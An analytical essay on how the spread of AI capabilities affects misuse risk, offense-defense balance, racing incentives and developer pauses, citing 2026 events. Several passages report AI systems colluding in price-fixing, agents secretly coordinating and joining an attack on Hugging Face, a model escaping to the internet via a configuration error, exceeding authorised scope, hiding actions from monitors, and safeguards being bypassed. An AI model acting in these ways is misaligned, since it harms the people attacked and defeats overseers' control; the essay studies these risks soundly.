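Defences take time to build, and the lag before followers acquire a capability provides some of that time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time available an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability, or at the latest when the first system has it, and ends when the capability is widely available.

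Toner thinks it is unrealistic to keep a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, away from everyone indefinitely, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Controls on real bombs are somewhat enforceable because the bombs still need enriched uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that even this enforcement has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

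Governments and companies can lengthen a buffer by delaying the release of open equivalents or forecasting the capability earlier. In 2025, Toner thought AI companies' tests already gave a clear forecast of models that could help novices make known pathogens, so the buffer for that danger had begun.

She doesn't claim that buffers will always be long enough. Several new threats could arrive at once, or somebody could find a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse. People have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools, but none of containing machines more capable than themselves. For a follower's system that escapes its owner's control, c could therefore be much lower than it is for ordinary crime.

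*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Most AI policy acts on the first two steps, whereas adaptation takes those as given and acts on the other three. In the table, the cyberattack examples come from this paper, and the pathogen examples are measures Toner suggests.

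| Type of measure | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance: fewer attempts | international agreements to bring attackers to justice | screening of orders for synthetic DNA |
| Defence: fewer attempts succeed | AI tools for cyber defence, shared warnings | stockpiles of protective equipment |
| Remedy: less damage from each success | spare capacity and plans for rapid repair | vaccines that factories can produce quickly |

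Halving each of the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the damage from each success would cut the expected damage to an eighth, because the effects multiply. But a remedy is useful only if enough people and institutions survive the initial harm to carry it out.

### A buffer in practice: hacking in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and build complete attacks that exploit them without human help. Anthropic kept it from the public but, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave about 50 organisations access to look for flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 150 more organisations joined in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

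The partners quickly found more flaws than they had expected to deal with in ordinary times. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, with these results.

| Stage reached by 22 May | Serious flaws in open-source projects |
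|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported a flaw that it rated serious | 6,202 |
| People had checked the report | 1,752 |
| People had confirmed that the flaw was serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had told the project's maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had repaired it | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that maintainers had asked to see before anyone checked them. Maintainers had repaired about one in seven of the 530. Anthropic expected many more repairs soon, since it usually gives maintainers 90 days, and it thought it had missed some repairs that nobody announced. But it admitted that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Repairing a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies repairing their own code were faster. They used a public Claude model to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The May figures cover only about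 the first six weeks of the programme and don't show how many flaws remained when other developers caught up.

Models less capable overall than Mythos Preview could already help attackers find flaws. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes an April test in which the security company AISLE gave eight other models a piece of code containing a flaw that Anthropic had showcased. All eight, including a small open model, found it. This was easier than searching a whole program, and the models were much less consistent on another flaw. Building attacks remained harder. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, published in July, a co-founder of the security company Semgrep said that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at building working attacks.

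Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and delayed the release of its weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on a benchmark of flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The gap between the two models was less than five months. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

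Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). They add that the model's abilities can also help defenders.

Defences still hindered GLM-5.3 when it turned Firefox's published fixes into attacks. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, previously unknown flaw to get past Firefox's other protections. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October, after the researchers reported it. They also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, which failed, but they caution that better prompts or a more capable open model might succeed.

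Defenders can also lose their lead while announcing a repair. In October, two teams of defenders using AI found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* reports that website owners got 18 hours' notice of the repair, but details of the flaws leaked more than 12 hours before it was due. Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* reports that the internet company Cloudflare then detected millions of attempted attacks. Sundararajan's *Black October* explains that the first repair did not cover older versions of PHP, and volunteers did much of the work.

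Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, defends his earlier view that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had been openly released in April. He expected more attacks but no sudden change in danger, and he notes that finding a flaw is only one of several steps towards doing harm. He largely kept this view after the events of October, but was nervous about it. The absence of a catastrophe in the two months after GLM-5.3's release doesn't settle the matter, since it may mean that the capability was less dangerous than some people feared or that defenders had used the buffer well.

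### When defence keeps up

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe model several kinds of conflict, including cyberattacks. Their models predict that when attackers and defenders both invest more in a technology, this favours attackers at first and defenders later.

A simple version for software shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find a share f of them. Defenders repair every flaw they find, so attackers can use only the flaws they find that defenders miss. On average, that leaves 100 × f × (1 − f) usable flaws.

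| Share that each side finds | Flaws that attackers can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

Better AI for both attackers and defenders makes the program less safe until each side finds half of the flaws, and safer after that. This assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find. If each side finds 90% of the flaws but defenders repair only one in seven of theirs, attackers can use about 78% of all the flaws. AI that finds flaws faster than people can repair them may therefore delay the point at which defenders benefit.

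The assumption that attackers and defenders search for flaws independently is probably too pessimistic about defence. Models from different developers tend to make the same mistakes, so they may also tend to find the same flaws. If so, defenders who search first with a model at least as good as the attackers' could find most of what the attackers would find later. Similarity between models helps here, which is one reason to give defenders early access.

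The balance between attack and defense may be worse outside software. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine has to go through trials, production and distribution, however quickly AI designs it.

### When one attacker is enough

Even in the last row of the table, there is a 63% chance that attackers can use at least one flaw. That might be tolerable if each flaw exposed a single company, but not if one successful attack could cause a disaster.

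In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered a way to make an atomic bomb from easily available materials. Most people would never have built one, but a few would have, and they could have destroyed many cities. He suggests that at some level of technology civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it has much stronger policing and global governance than it has now. An invention might also carry a hidden danger that kills everyone when somebody tests it. AI could lead to either kind of disaster, since a hostile user could cause one deliberately with a downloaded model and a careless developer could cause one accidentally by testing a new model.

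Very good defences can fail against enough attempts. If one person in a million tried to use an easily available weapon, there would be about 8,000 attempts worldwide. Defences with a 99.99% chance of stopping each attempt would still have a 55% chance of missing at least one. In such a case, reducing the number of people who can make an attempt is worth more than a small improvement in defence. Hacking doesn't yet seem to fit this pattern, since a hacker usually has to exploit several flaws and take several further steps to do great harm, and defenders can interrupt any of these steps.

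If the world is vulnerable in Bostrom's sense, an adaptation buffer only postpones disaster unless defenders use the time to build something that stops nearly every attempt to cause it.

### Harm that no single system causes

The formula for effective risk treats each follower's system separately. Some dangers come from interactions between systems, and these could remain even if every developer chose a safety level of 1. If ten followers each have an effective risk of 1%, the total risk is about 10%. A separate 10% chance of a disaster caused by interactions would raise it to about 19%.

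*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes how competition could push people out of decisions. In this scenario, companies first use AI to help their managers and then to replace them, because companies that wait for human approval lose business to faster rivals. The automated companies trade more and more among themselves, until people can no longer follow what they do, and can't shut them down without great harm. The companies eventually use up things that people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water. Each AI system may do what its company set it to do, so there is no single faulty system to repair.

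If these systems really served their owners, some owners could ask them for a warning and for help in negotiating limits, but that would work only if the owners noticed the danger in time and could trust their competitors to keep to the limits. The cyber case shows a mild form of the pressure Critch describes. GLM-5.3's fastest attack on Firefox took 12 hours, while maintainers needed two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write repairs. A company in this position has a good reason to let AI install the repairs too, without waiting for a person to check them, and every company that does so leaves people with a little less control.

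*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates conflict, in which systems with partly opposed goals fail to cooperate, from collusion, in which systems cooperate when they shouldn't. Experiments provide some evidence about both.

In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of them. The scenarios were fictional and no real cities were at stake, so the figure is a poor guide to what would happen if governments used AI in a crisis. The simulations do show that models that refuse harmful requests from a user may still escalate against each other when their role calls for it.

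In February 2026, the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded rival AI models to fix prices in a simulation where it ran a vending-machine business and was told to make as much money as possible. The agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July cooperated on a much larger scale. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents all came from one developer, so the incident is weak evidence of whether rival developers' systems would cooperate in the same way.

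### Systems that check one another

The argument for many systems is that they can monitor, contain and compete with each other, so that no developer could dominate the rest. A company could, for example, use one developer's model to look for sabotage in another's work. The response to the Hugging Face attack gives this argument some support. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from a Chinese follower, to help defend itself against the agents of an American leader. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that claim overstated.

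AI systems can check each other best if they fail for different reasons. If each of three models has an 80% chance of noticing a dangerous action, independent checks by all three would miss it less than 1% of the time. If the models all overlook the same things, they would miss it 20% of the time, the same as one model alone. So shared faults make it less useful for models to supervise each other, even where those faults lower the total risk from separate deployments.

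*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this problem is growing. Language models that judged other models' work gave higher scores to those whose mistakes resembled their own, and more capable models made more similar mistakes. Distillation could make the problem worse, since a follower's model trained on the leader's outputs may learn to make some of the same mistakes.

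In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for having many developers. They want policy on catastrophic risks to rely mainly on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. They argue that restricting AI to a few trusted companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure, where one mistake or theft could affect everybody. They would put the main defences against misuse outside the model. For example, an AI model can't reliably detect whether an email it is writing is part of a fraud, but the recipient's email filter has more information and also protects against human fraudsters.

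Narayanan and Kapoor expect that there will be time for this, because organisations take decades to adapt to major technologies. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, though it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. As an example of successful adaptation, they point to the automatic trading halts that regulators introduced after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. Similar measures could help with the dangers of interaction between AI systems, because they give people time to catch up with systems that react faster than they do.

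But slow adoption can also help attackers. A criminal with a downloaded model doesn't have to retrain staff or pass a safety review, while the hospital he attacks may have to do both before it can defend itself with AI. The resilience argument is therefore stronger for AI that transforms the economy gradually than for a capability that a few people can use immediately. It also assumes that people keep control of AI in general, and a follower's careless deployment might end that control.

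One more developer makes the world safer only if it improves the defences enough to offset the risk it adds. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of failure or misuse, and defences contain half of these incidents. The total risk, meaning the chance of at least one uncontained incident, is about 23%. If a sixth, equally careless developer raises the share contained to 55%, the total risk rises to 24%, but if it raises the share to 60%, the total falls to 22%. To keep the total at 23%, the sixth developer has to cut the share of incidents that defences fail to contain by about a sixth.

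A sixth developer with a new approach to security might manage this, but one with a near copy of the leader's model probably wouldn't, since defenders could get the same help from the leader's model. It might still be worth having because it would limit the leader's power, which these figures leave out. With an open release, defences would have to improve much more if many of the people who download the model are as likely to do harm as a developer. Going from five deployers to 500 would require defences that fail only a hundredth as often. Most users are far less dangerous than that, so the outcome depends mainly on how much harm the few most careless or hostile ones could do before anybody stopped them.

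## How expected diffusion changes the incentive to race

Developers can usually expect their rivals to catch up, and this affects how they behave before anyone has won. If a follower will have a similar system within a year or two, coming first is worth less, so developers have less reason to cut corners to get there. But a developer may also see less point in being careful if a follower could cause a disaster anyway. A developer may instead decide not to race and wait to copy whoever wins.

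### How much the cost of losing has to fall

Diffusion lowers enmity (e) if a loser can later sell similar products or protect itself with a similar system. It also adds a second deployment that can go wrong. The small game with two equal developers gives a rough idea of which effect is larger. In that game, if either system can cause a disaster by itself, both developers choose a safety level of

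s = 2(2 − e)/(em)

and the total risk is 1 − s². The table uses a decisiveness (m) of 5.

| Who deploys | Enmity, e | Safety level, s | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 0.9 | 0.44 | 56% |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.60 | 64% |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.67 | 56% |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.74 | 45% |

The break-even point is e = 0.75, where a safe loser gets a quarter of what the winner gets, up from a tenth at e = 0.9. If diffusion improves the loser's position by less than this, it raises total risk even though both developers become more careful. At e = 0.8, for example, each system is considerably safer than the winner's was before, but the two together pose more risk than that one system did.

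Enmity doesn't have to fall as far in a less hostile race. It has to drop to about 0.77 if it starts at 1, but only to 0.69 if it starts at 0.7, because a loser with more to protect already takes more care with its own system.

If developers ignored what they would deploy after losing, the risk at e = 0.75 would be 72%, and enmity would have to fall to 0.6 to bring it back to 56%. So diffusion is more dangerous when developers don't expect it.

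Enmity depends on the ratio of the loser's payoff to the winner's. It would fall from 0.9 to 0.75 if the loser's payoff rose from 0.1 to 0.25 while the winner's stayed at 1, or if the winner's fell from 1 to 0.4 while the loser's stayed at 0.1. If competition halved both payoffs, the ratio would stay the same, and so would the developers' safety levels. A price war that sharply reduces everyone's profits therefore doesn't necessarily make the race safer.

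### Why a short lag may not be enough

Followers that catch up quickly don't always reduce the prize by much. Suppose that a technology produces the same benefits every year, and that a developer values benefits 10% less for each year it has to wait for them. The winner gets everything until the follower catches up, and from then on the two divide the benefits in fixed shares. Comparing what each gets in total gives these levels of enmity:

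| Lag | Equal shares after the lag | Winner keeps 80% | Winner keeps 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 4 years | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

How the benefits are divided after the follower catches up matters more than how long catching up takes. With equal shares, enmity falls far below the break-even point even if the lag is four years. But if the winner permanently keeps 90% of the benefits, enmity is still 0.9 even when the follower catches up in a year. In that case, the loser's system adds its full danger to the total, and winning is worth almost as much as before.

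A first deployer might keep most of the benefits because its customers find it hard to switch, or because it used its lead to gain a military position that rivals can't reverse. If its advantage were decisive, it could also prevent the loser from deploying, and the risk would come only from its own system. The worst case is an intermediate advantage, which lets the winner keep most of the benefits but not stop others from deploying.

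Diffusion probably lowers enmity more between companies than between hostile states. A company that comes second can still make a good profit from a similar product. A government may fear what its rival could do during a one-year lead, and the prospect of catching up afterwards might not reassure it.

### Whether danger from others makes care pointless

In the game above, a developer's own precautions still make a difference when its followers are careless, unless disaster is certain, because the danger from others reduces the value of winning and the value of care by the same proportion.

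The result changes if precautions cost money as well as slowing the developer down. Suppose winning is worth 1, and a safety measure that costs 0.06 removes a 10% chance that a developer's system causes a disaster. If there is no other danger, the measure is worth 0.1 to a developer that is sure to win, so the developer pays for it. If others have a 50% chance of causing a disaster anyway, the measure is worth only 0.05, so the developer doesn't pay for it. Diffusion is therefore more likely to discourage expensive precautions, such as strong security for model weights, than to make a developer rush to win, since a later disaster could take away the benefits of winning.

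Players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* imitated careless rivals. They may have been trying to keep up, or simply copying. The experiment doesn't show that people give up on safety because disaster seems likely anyway, since a rival's unsafe choice couldn't cause a player a setback.

### Waiting to copy

If copying is cheap, a developer may prefer to let a rival go first. The payoffs in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* can represent this choice. The first developer to deploy pays a cost of I. The follower pays nothing and gets a share f of the system's value, V. The system is safe with probability s, and otherwise each developer suffers a loss of D:

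leader's payoff = (1 − f)sV − (1 − s)D − I

follower's payoff = fsV − (1 − s)D

Going first is better than following if V is greater than I / [(1 − 2f)s], where f is the follower's share of the value. With I = 10 and s = 0.8, V must exceed 12.5 if the follower gets nothing, 25 if it gets a quarter, and 62.5 if it gets 40%. If the follower gets half, neither developer wants to go first, however large V is.

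With D = 100 and nothing for the follower, the leader expects to gain from deploying only if V is above 37.5. Between 12.5 and 37.5, each developer would deploy at an expected loss because following would be even worse. The paper calls this range the "suicide region". If the follower received a 40% share, developers would not deploy until V reached 62.5, the lowest value at which deployment benefits the two developers together. The paper suggests guaranteeing such a share through a windfall clause, an agreement to share the gains from very advanced AI. Easy copying would change the payoffs in a similar way without any agreement.

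Copying is less attractive in practice than in this example, because it isn't free and may produce a weaker system. A leader that expects to lose its advantage to copiers may also put more effort into secrecy, which would restore much of the prize. The leading companies are racing even though open models trail theirs by only months.

Waiting makes the world safer only while every developer able to go first is waiting. Until one of them goes ahead, the delay helps if somebody uses it for safety research. A government that wants the technology for its security may go ahead even if it expects others to copy the technology. The copiers can deploy soon afterwards, each with its own chance of causing a disaster.

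Gan considers the extreme case in which every company publishes its findings about AI capabilities immediately. No company can then get ahead of the others, because each discovery moves them all forward. Each company also bears the full danger that its research adds, because that research advances everybody's systems. In his example, three companies cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 0.06%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%.

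Publication would achieve less in practice. Gan notes that a delay before release gives the publishing company a head start, that companies would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would also benefit. He also assumes that the companies share one source of danger, and that the total danger depends on their common rate of progress. If each company could cause a disaster through its own mistakes, or if publication brought in new deployers, the risk would be higher than 6%.

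### Five recent models

The five models below differ both in what a loser gets and in whose system can cause the disaster.

| Model | What the loser gets | Whose system creates the danger | Can a loser deploy after someone has won? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | the winner's payoff minus a variable advantage | the winner's | no |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | a share of the value, usually close to zero | the first to deploy | no |
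| Polborn | no prize, but it survives if nothing goes wrong | the least restricted | everyone has a system, but the game does not continue after the contest |
| Fudenberg and Koh | continuing profits, which fall as the rival advances | the most capable | nobody wins for good, and followers keep developing |
| Gan | its existing business, but not the prize | every company's | yes, until it completes the same stage of development |

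**A variable advantage for the winner.** In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

where s is its own safety level (1 under a moratorium, 0.85 in a race) and r is its rival's. W is the winner's advantage, which has the same role as enmity, and C is the cost of losing control of the technology. The 2013 model could not represent a disaster worse than losing to a fully hostile rival, but here C can be any size.

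If the states are equally capable and technological uncertainty is low (0.1 in the model's units), a mutual moratorium is stable when the cost of disaster (C) is at least 1.6 for a prize (W) of 1, or at least 0.8 for a prize of 0.7. A smaller prize therefore makes restraint possible at a lower cost of disaster. This result depends on the assumption that the race ends with the first superintelligence. The paper acknowledges that a loser might still develop its own and suggests extending the model to include this.

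**A danger set by the least restricted system.** In Polborn's model, a developer's expected payoff is

(1 − F) × P(win) × b − F

where b is the benefit of winning as a multiple of the harm from a catastrophe, and F is the probability that the least restricted system causes one. In his example with two developers, where b is 0.1, halving b reduces the risk in the safest equilibrium from 42% to 27%.

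Diffusion reduces the risk only if it makes winning less valuable to the developer that most wants to win. If nine developers out of ten valued the prize less, but the keenest wanted it as much as before, the risk would not change. A general fall in profits might therefore have little effect on a race that includes one government determined to come first. This follows from the assumption that a system adds danger only if it is less restricted than all the others.

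**A danger set by the frontier.** Fudenberg and Koh have no final prize. At any moment a firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns

exp(αA − βB)

where α measures how much its own progress helps it and β how much its rival's progress hurts it. The safety threshold rises at a speed of g, and the firms' top speed is 1. If the danger above the threshold is a constant rate λ, the result depends on two cutoffs:

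- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing, in which both firms advance only as fast as safety does, is not.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but constant racing is not.

Diffusion can therefore have opposite effects, depending on how it changes profits. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so pacing is possible at λ = 0.6. If a rival's progress became half as harmful (β = 0.5), the lower cutoff would rise to 0.75 and pacing would no longer be possible, because both firms would profit more from advancing together and would give up more profit by slowing down. If a firm's own progress became less profitable instead (α = 1.5, with β still 1), the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.75, which favours pacing.

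**A danger from every company.** In Gan's model, a company compares the benefits of arriving a month earlier with the danger this adds. It slows down only as long as another month of delay would reduce the cumulative danger by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)p

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the chance of winning, and p is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three companies and p = 0.5, this hurdle is 8.3% a month. If the companies agreed on a common pace, it would be 0.25%, because no company could gain the prize by arriving earlier than the rest.

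Every company keeps its existing business unless there is a catastrophe, and the winner gets the prize as well. This lets us translate p into enmity and compare the results with those of the other models.

| Prize's share, p | Equivalent enmity, e | Computing power spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 95% | 81% |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 8% | 49% |

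All three rows include the danger from every company, so they show the benefit of a smaller prize without the added danger of more companies deploying. That benefit is large, but Gan's scenario starts from a very high risk and leaves out any danger after the race.

### Whether the models disagree about the prize or the danger

In most of the models, a smaller gap between winning and losing makes a moratorium easier to maintain, leads developers to wait for a more valuable system before deploying, or reduces their spending on speed. The exception is Fudenberg and Koh's result for β, where a less harmful rival makes joint racing more profitable. The firms in their model earn money as they advance, so they have a reason to move quickly even if neither can win.

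Polborn and Gan differ more on how the number of developers affects the danger. In Polborn's example, ten developers are half as dangerous as two. Gan finds that the risk rises from 53% with two companies to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. In his main version, adding companies reduces each one's share of the total danger, so each has less reason to slow down. When he instead holds each company's own danger fixed, the contest's contribution to the hurdle peaks at three companies and then declines, because the prize is spread over more of them. This resembles Polborn's result, but Gan's total risk still rises in all his calculations for one to five companies, because their dangers add up. In Polborn's model, however, a tenth system adds no danger if it is as restricted as the other nine.

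The papers also differ on whether a worse catastrophe would make developers more careful. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a more severe catastrophe (a higher C) favours a moratorium. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, severity (D) cancels out, because if one developer waits, its rival makes the same risky deployment instead. D would matter if waiting led to a safer deployment or to none.

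Changing the assumptions in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* one at a time shows how much each affects the result. The table gives the lowest cost of disaster, C, at which a state prefers a moratorium to racing if the loser also deploys and either system can cause the disaster, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| | Only the winner deploys, W = 1 | Only the winner deploys, W = 0.7 | Both deploy, W = 1 | Both deploy, W = 0.7 |
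|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its rival has stopped | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Its rival is racing | 8.9 | 5.9 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The prize matters more than the number of deployers if the rival has stopped, but the number of deployers matters far more if the rival is racing. With only one deployment, a state that joins the race mostly replaces its rival's risk with its own, so the total risk rises only from 12% to 15%. With two deployments, joining raises the total risk from 15% to 28%, which gives a state that fears disaster a much stronger reason to stay out. The calculation assumes that a state under a moratorium later deploys only a perfectly safe system, which makes staying out look better than it would be.

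Gan separates the two influences in his model. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%. If companies still competed for the prize but each took full account of the danger it creates, the risk would fall to 33%. The prize is therefore the stronger influence in this scenario. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 25% risk, companies' failure to count the danger to others explains slightly more than half of the difference between racing and a common pace. Gan averages this share over the two orders in which the influences can be removed.

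The assumption about later deployments also affects a common argument for racing, that a careful developer should win so that a careless one does not. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this added motive the "saviour premium" and sets it at D multiplied by the difference between the two developers' safety levels. If D is 100 and a developer believes its own safety level is 0.9 and its rival's is 0.7, the premium is 20. With a deployment cost of 10, the developer would want to go first even if the prize were worth nothing.

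This argument holds only if the winner's deployment prevents the loser's. If both developers will deploy regardless of who wins, and either system can cause the disaster, the chance of a safe outcome is 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% and the premium disappears. If the careful developer would not deploy after losing, the chance of a safe outcome is 70%, so racing and winning would lower that chance unless the careful developer could stop its rival or make its rival's system safer.

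## What one developer's restraint achieves when others deploy

A careful leader that cannot stop its rivals can still make its own system safer, pause its work, or share its safety methods with them. If only the winner's system could cause a disaster, making that system safer would be enough. If every deployer adds risk, the leader's care removes only a small part of the total, and its effect on the other developers matters more.

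### Five developers at 10% each

Suppose five developers deploy, each system has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, and the leader wins the race.

| | Only the winner's system counts | All five systems count |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes extra care | 10% | 41% |
| The leader halves its own risk | 5% | 38% |
| The leader removes all of its own risk | 0% | 34% |
| The leader and two followers halve their risks | 5% | 31% |
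| All five halve their risks | 5% | 23% |

If the leader halves its own risk, total risk falls by half when only the winner deploys, but by only about a twelfth when all five developers do. The reduction is 5 percentage points in the first case and 3.3 in the second, so the leader's effort keeps two-thirds of its value. The other third is lost to cases where a follower would have caused a disaster anyway.

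Once the leader has halved its own risk, helping one follower do the same lowers the total risk to 34%, while halving its own risk again lowers it only to 36%.

If the failures aren't independent, the leader may achieve even less alone. Suppose each system's 10% risk comes entirely from one flaw in a method that all five developers use. The total risk is then also 10%. If only the leader halves the danger from the flaw in its own system, the total stays at 10%, because the followers' systems are as dangerous as before. If all five developers halve it, the total falls to 5%.

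### What a pause buys and what it costs

A pause lowers risk only if the developer uses the time well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of advanced AI, but he thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he would spend the time on monitoring and isolating models, alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and better tests.

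A pause shortens the leader's lead and may let a less careful developer deploy first. Suppose it would halve the leader's risk of causing a disaster from 10% to 5%, and the only rival's risk is 20%. If only the winner's system counts, the pause is worthwhile as long as it has less than a one-in-three chance of letting the rival win. If both developers will deploy regardless and either system can cause the disaster, the order makes no difference, and the pause lowers the total risk from 28% to 24%. As with the argument for racing, who comes first matters less when the losers deploy too.

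A pause also leaves followers with less to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. These developers train on American models' outputs, buy training data later at lower prices, and learn from published or stolen research. ChinaTalk puts them six to seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. The longer figure builds on a calculation by IFP, an American think tank, which uses a starting point of about 16 times as much compute for the leading American companies as for the Chinese developers. The lag formula gives a similar result, about 12 months, if each year efficiency triples and the followers' compute grows fivefold.

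The table shows what these figures could mean for a pause, assuming a lag of 7 months with copying and 13 months without. Month 0 is when the leader would have reached a given capability if it had not paused.

| Length of pause | Leader arrives | Follower arrives | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | month 0 | month 7 | 7 months |
| 3 months | month 3 | month 10 | 7 months |
| 6 months | month 6 | month 13 | 7 months |
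| 9 months | month 9 | month 13 | 4 months |
| 13 months | month 13 | month 13 | none |

For the first six months, the pause delays the follower as much as the leader. After that, the follower advances without copying the leader, and the lead shrinks. This is a best case for the leader, since a real follower would use the time to improve whatever doesn't depend on copying. ChinaTalk expects limits on American companies' compute or automated research to reduce their lead, though probably not eliminate it.

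The table also assumes that all the leading companies pause together. If only one does, followers can copy another company's model, and the pausing company loses ground to everybody.

ChinaTalk is more optimistic about companies that keep developing but delay their releases, because followers would then have only older models to learn from. But a company that uses an unreleased model internally has already deployed it. Delaying the release protects against copying and misuse but does little about a system that escapes control inside the company.

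### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in 2026.

| Announced or reported | Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models it planned to deploy | two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | its riskier training environments | several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | training and evaluation of its most capable models | until 1 October |
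| September | OpenAI | the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | shelved |
| November | Anthropic | the first stage of training its next generation of models | at least six weeks |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describe the August pauses, which followed the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Dupré, 2026) reports that OpenAI slowed down because of concerns about security and alignment. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* reports that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

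OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI blocked internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before resuming training. So even a short pause produced some safety work. But METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

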